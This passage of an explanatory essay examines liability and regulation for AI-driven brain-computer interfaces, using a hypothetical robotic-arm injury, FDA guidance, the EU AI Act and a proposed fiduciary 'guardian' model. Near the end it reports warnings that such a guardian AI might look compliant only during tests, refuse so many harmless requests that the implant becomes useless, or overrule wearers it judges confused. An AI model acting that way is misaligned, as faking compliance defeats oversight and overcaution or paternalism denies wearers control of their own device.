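Liability for negligence normally also depends on whether the risk was reasonable. A small risk to a dinner guest may well be reasonable for a man who has no other way to pick up a glass, but less so if his clinic had told him to keep people out of the arm's reach. Bublitz and colleagues, who also considered the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, suggest reconsidering negligence liability for BCIs that restore lost abilities. They encourage researchers, engineers and doctors to write standards for permissible uses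 and risks, which courts could consult.

For compensation, they favour strict liability, under which the user pays even if nobody proves carelessness. Priya would probably get her money sooner, especially if Tomas had insurance. But the cost would fall on Tomas, who has the least power to improve the arm, unless he or his insurer could recover it from the company.

The team also describes an epistemic gap, where it is unclear whether the person or the BCI started a movement. Somebody may be at fault, but Priya cannot prove who. Tomas's own account would not prove it either, since wearers can be wrong about what they caused. A log of his decoded commands and the program's decisions would be better evidence, if it covered the moments before the hand closed.

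### The clinic and the companies

*Emergent Neurotechnologies and Challenges to Responsibility Frameworks* raises the question of whether to sue the surgeon who implanted a device, the neurologist who programmed it or its developer, and whether to do so for malpractice, for a defective product or more directly. It also mentions criminals who interfere with implants, who would be further suspects in Priya's case.

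Tomas's clinician would most likely have to answer for mistakes in his setup, such as making the grip too strong or sending him home before he could reliably stop the arm. In malpractice cases, courts compare a clinician with competent colleagues, but so few people have used such arms at home that courts would have little practice to compare with. Priya's claim would also be harder to win in many courts because she was not the clinician's patient.

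The company would have to answer for its design and warnings. A program that can't distinguish a hand from a glass looks like a design defect. But in the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims that a device should have been safer than the FDA required. People can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements. Deep brain stimulators have this approval, but BCIs for long-term use do not yet. If they get it, juries will have fewer chances to reject a design that the FDA has accepted.

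The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, makes it easier to sue. It treats software as a product, so Priya could claim against the supplier of the camera program as well as the company. Makers also remain liable for defects introduced by updates they control. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one once she has shown that it is likely, which would help her with the epistemic gap.

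Tomas would be much less responsible if, the week before, the supplier had sent out an update that made the hand close from further away and nobody had told him. A real responsibility gap would remain only if everyone had taken reasonable care and the program had failed in a way that no sensible test would have revealed. Priya could still get compensation under strict liability, but without a finding that anyone had done wrong.

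### What the FDA recommends

The FDA issued guidance in May 2021 on implanted BCIs for people with paralysis or amputation, and the agency's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* still lists it. The FDA calls it a "leapfrog" guidance, meaning its initial thinking about an emerging technology, and companies do not have to follow it. The recommendations concern testing and trial design. The FDA advises companies to analyse the hazards of software that controls wheelchairs, computers or artificial limbs, including hazards from algorithm updates. It also advises them to look for hazards in how people use a device, which can exist even when the device works exactly as specified, and this would have given a company good reason to test Tomas's arm at a dinner table.

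A second guidance document, the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. Most of its examples are machines such as ventilators and insulin pumps, but parts of it may apply to implanted brain stimulators. The document isn't binding either, and it leaves the specifics of machine learning to discussions between the company and the agency.

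Here the FDA addresses the question of who is in charge much more directly. It recommends limiting how much energy a device delivers and how quickly that amount can change, and logging mode changes and clinicians' interventions. If the device detects a fault and switches to a simpler mode, the design should not impede a user who wants to take over, and the maker should allow for that user's reaction time. The FDA also warns that users may trust automation too much, lose track of what it is doing, and lose the skills they need to take over from it.

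But the "user" may be a doctor, a nurse or the patient. The FDA asks makers to consider whether patients will be able to change the target level, without recommending that they should. It also advises that the device alert the user when it has stayed at a limit too long without achieving the intended result. Such an alert might have helped the man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator kept dropping to its lowest current. However, a company could follow this advice by alerting his clinic without giving him any new control.

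### Rules in Europe, Chile and China

Two articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant to control. The first, Article 5, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025. The Act's preamble mentions that machine-brain interfaces could make such manipulation easier. It also states that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, so whether a therapeutic stimulator is exempt would depend largely on what the patient had agreed to.

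Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. It does not require the overseer to be the wearer. These duties do not apply yet. An amending law took effect in July 2026 and moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

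UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers autonomy, freedom of thought and neural data, but it is not a treaty, and Tomas could not sue a company for ignoring it.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and for information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. That case was about data, but the amendment also protects brain activity itself, so a Chilean court might apply it to a stimulator that changed someone's brain activity without permission.

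China regulates implants mainly as medical devices, so NEO needed approval before going on sale. The country's Personal Information Protection Law adds stricter conditions for handling health and biometric data. In its 2024 ethics guidelines for BCI research, the government also asks researchers to respect people's autonomy, but the guidelines are not legally binding.

### The MIND Act

The United States has no federal law on neural data, although a few states regulate it through their privacy laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025). Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act* names California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana.

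In September 2025, three Democratic senators introduced the *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025*, or MIND Act. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to study how companies collect and use neural data and where existing law falls short. According to Inside Privacy, it would also require the White House science office to issue guidance on federal agencies' use of neurotechnology. The bill would not itself give wearers any new rights. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* lists it as still in committee.

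As well as privacy, the sponsors of the bill, S. 2925, are concerned about manipulation. They warn in its text that companies can use neural data to shape people's behaviour, emotions and decisions. Both concerns are about how people use the data, but a robotic arm can close on the wrong object even if nobody misuses data.

### Data, safety or control?

Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) argue that privacy laws control who sees data but do little to stop a device from influencing its wearer. A broader complaint is that most of the rules protect neural data and few address who decides what a device does.

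| Rule | Binding in late 2026? | Main subject | Control over the device's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on implanted BCIs | No | Safety | Indirectly, through software and use hazards |
| FDA guidance on closed-loop devices | No | Safety | Yes, but the user may be a clinician |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Yes | Manipulation | Bans some harmful influence on people |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not yet | Human oversight | Yes, but the overseer may be someone else |
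| UNESCO recommendation | No | Ethics, including data | As a principle |
| Chile's constitution | Yes | Brain activity and data | Possibly, if a device alters brain activity |
| US state privacy laws | Yes | Data | No |
| MIND Act | No, still a bill | Data | Only as a subject for study |
| China's device and privacy laws | Yes | Safety and data | Through safety review |

The complaint is fair about American privacy laws and mostly fair about the MIND Act, but it is wrong about the rules as a whole, because medical-device regulators and the EU do address control. However, their most specific provisions on control are either voluntary or not yet in force, and a company could satisfy them by giving the override to a clinic rather than the wearer. None of the binding rules in the table specifically entitles a wearer to limit how much the software does.

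### A duty to act for the wearer

Farahany's team proposes regulating BCI providers on a different basis, as fiduciaries like doctors, lawyers and trustees. Fiduciaries have a legal duty to act in the interests of people who depend on them and cannot easily check their work. The team reasons that a wearer is in an even weaker position than a patient or client, because decoding happens within milliseconds and may use signals the wearer is not aware of.

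Their model law would amend a state privacy act and apply to any business that collects or processes neural data. A duty of loyalty would forbid the business from using or selling the data in ways that conflict with the wearer's interests. A duty of care would require security, tests for manipulation and continuous monitoring of AI that interprets the data. Under a duty of confidentiality, the business could share the data only for the wearer's benefit and with explicit consent. It would also have to make the AI's substantial decisions explainable, so that wearers and regulators could check whose interests they served.

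The team wants engineers to build the same duties into the software. One AI model would decode brain signals and propose actions, and a separate "guardian" model would check each action or data transfer against written rules and block or redirect any that broke the rules. Ethicists, doctors and lawyers would help train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulated cases, and it could also learn from examples of how human fiduciaries behave. Testers would then try to trick it, and other software would watch for gradual changes in how strictly it applied the rules.

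In the team's main example, a paralysed person uses a robotic arm whose software can detect planning activity before the person is aware of an intention. The guardian would let this activity make the arm respond faster to a conscious intention, but not start a movement by itself. This rule would have kept Nancy Smith's piano keys from moving too soon, provided the software could reliably tell a conscious intention from the planning before it.

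### Who says what is good for the wearer?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define a user's best interest without limiting the user's autonomy. For example, a wearer might want to share brain recordings with a research group that the guardian rates as untrustworthy. The guardian's refusal would protect the wearer from possible harm but also overrule a decision the wearer had the right to make.

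The team suggests that the guardian should warn people instead of blocking them, and pause to ask questions if it detects confusion or pressure. Wearers could also have the power to overrule it. This is much better than a flat refusal, but the guardian would still determine who seemed confused. It might classify a wearer who angrily rejected its advice as unfit to choose, and the wearer would then have to pass its checks before it obeyed.

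A narrower duty would avoid much of this difficulty. A judge doesn't need a theory of the good life to see that a company should not take an advertiser's money to influence what a wearer buys. If the law focused on such conflicts of interest and left wearers to decide everything else, wearers would lose some protection against honest mistakes, but companies would have less excuse to overrule them for their own good.

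The guardian could also fail in the same ways as the model it supervises. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that the guardian might learn to look compliant during tests, misjudge an unfamiliar situation or refuse so many harmless requests that the implant became useless. They add that an implant's limited computing power would restrict how much checking could happen inside it.

Companies have reasons to resist the proposal from Farahany's team, which draws on the legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea that online platforms should be "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit when the company exploits its users. Farahany's team recognises this conflict and suggests corporate forms that allow directors to put users' interests in the company's charter, or independent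 trusts to hold the neural data.

The proposal would do less for Priya. The company would owe its special duties to Tomas, and the supplier of the camera program might owe none, because a program that only looks for objects on a table does not have to process neural data. Priya's lawyer would also want the log of what Tomas's brain signals had commanded. Under the model law, the company could share the log only for his benefit and with his consent. If the log showed that he had never tried to pull the arm back, he would have good reason to refuse, so legislators would need to let courts order its release when an implant has injured someone else.
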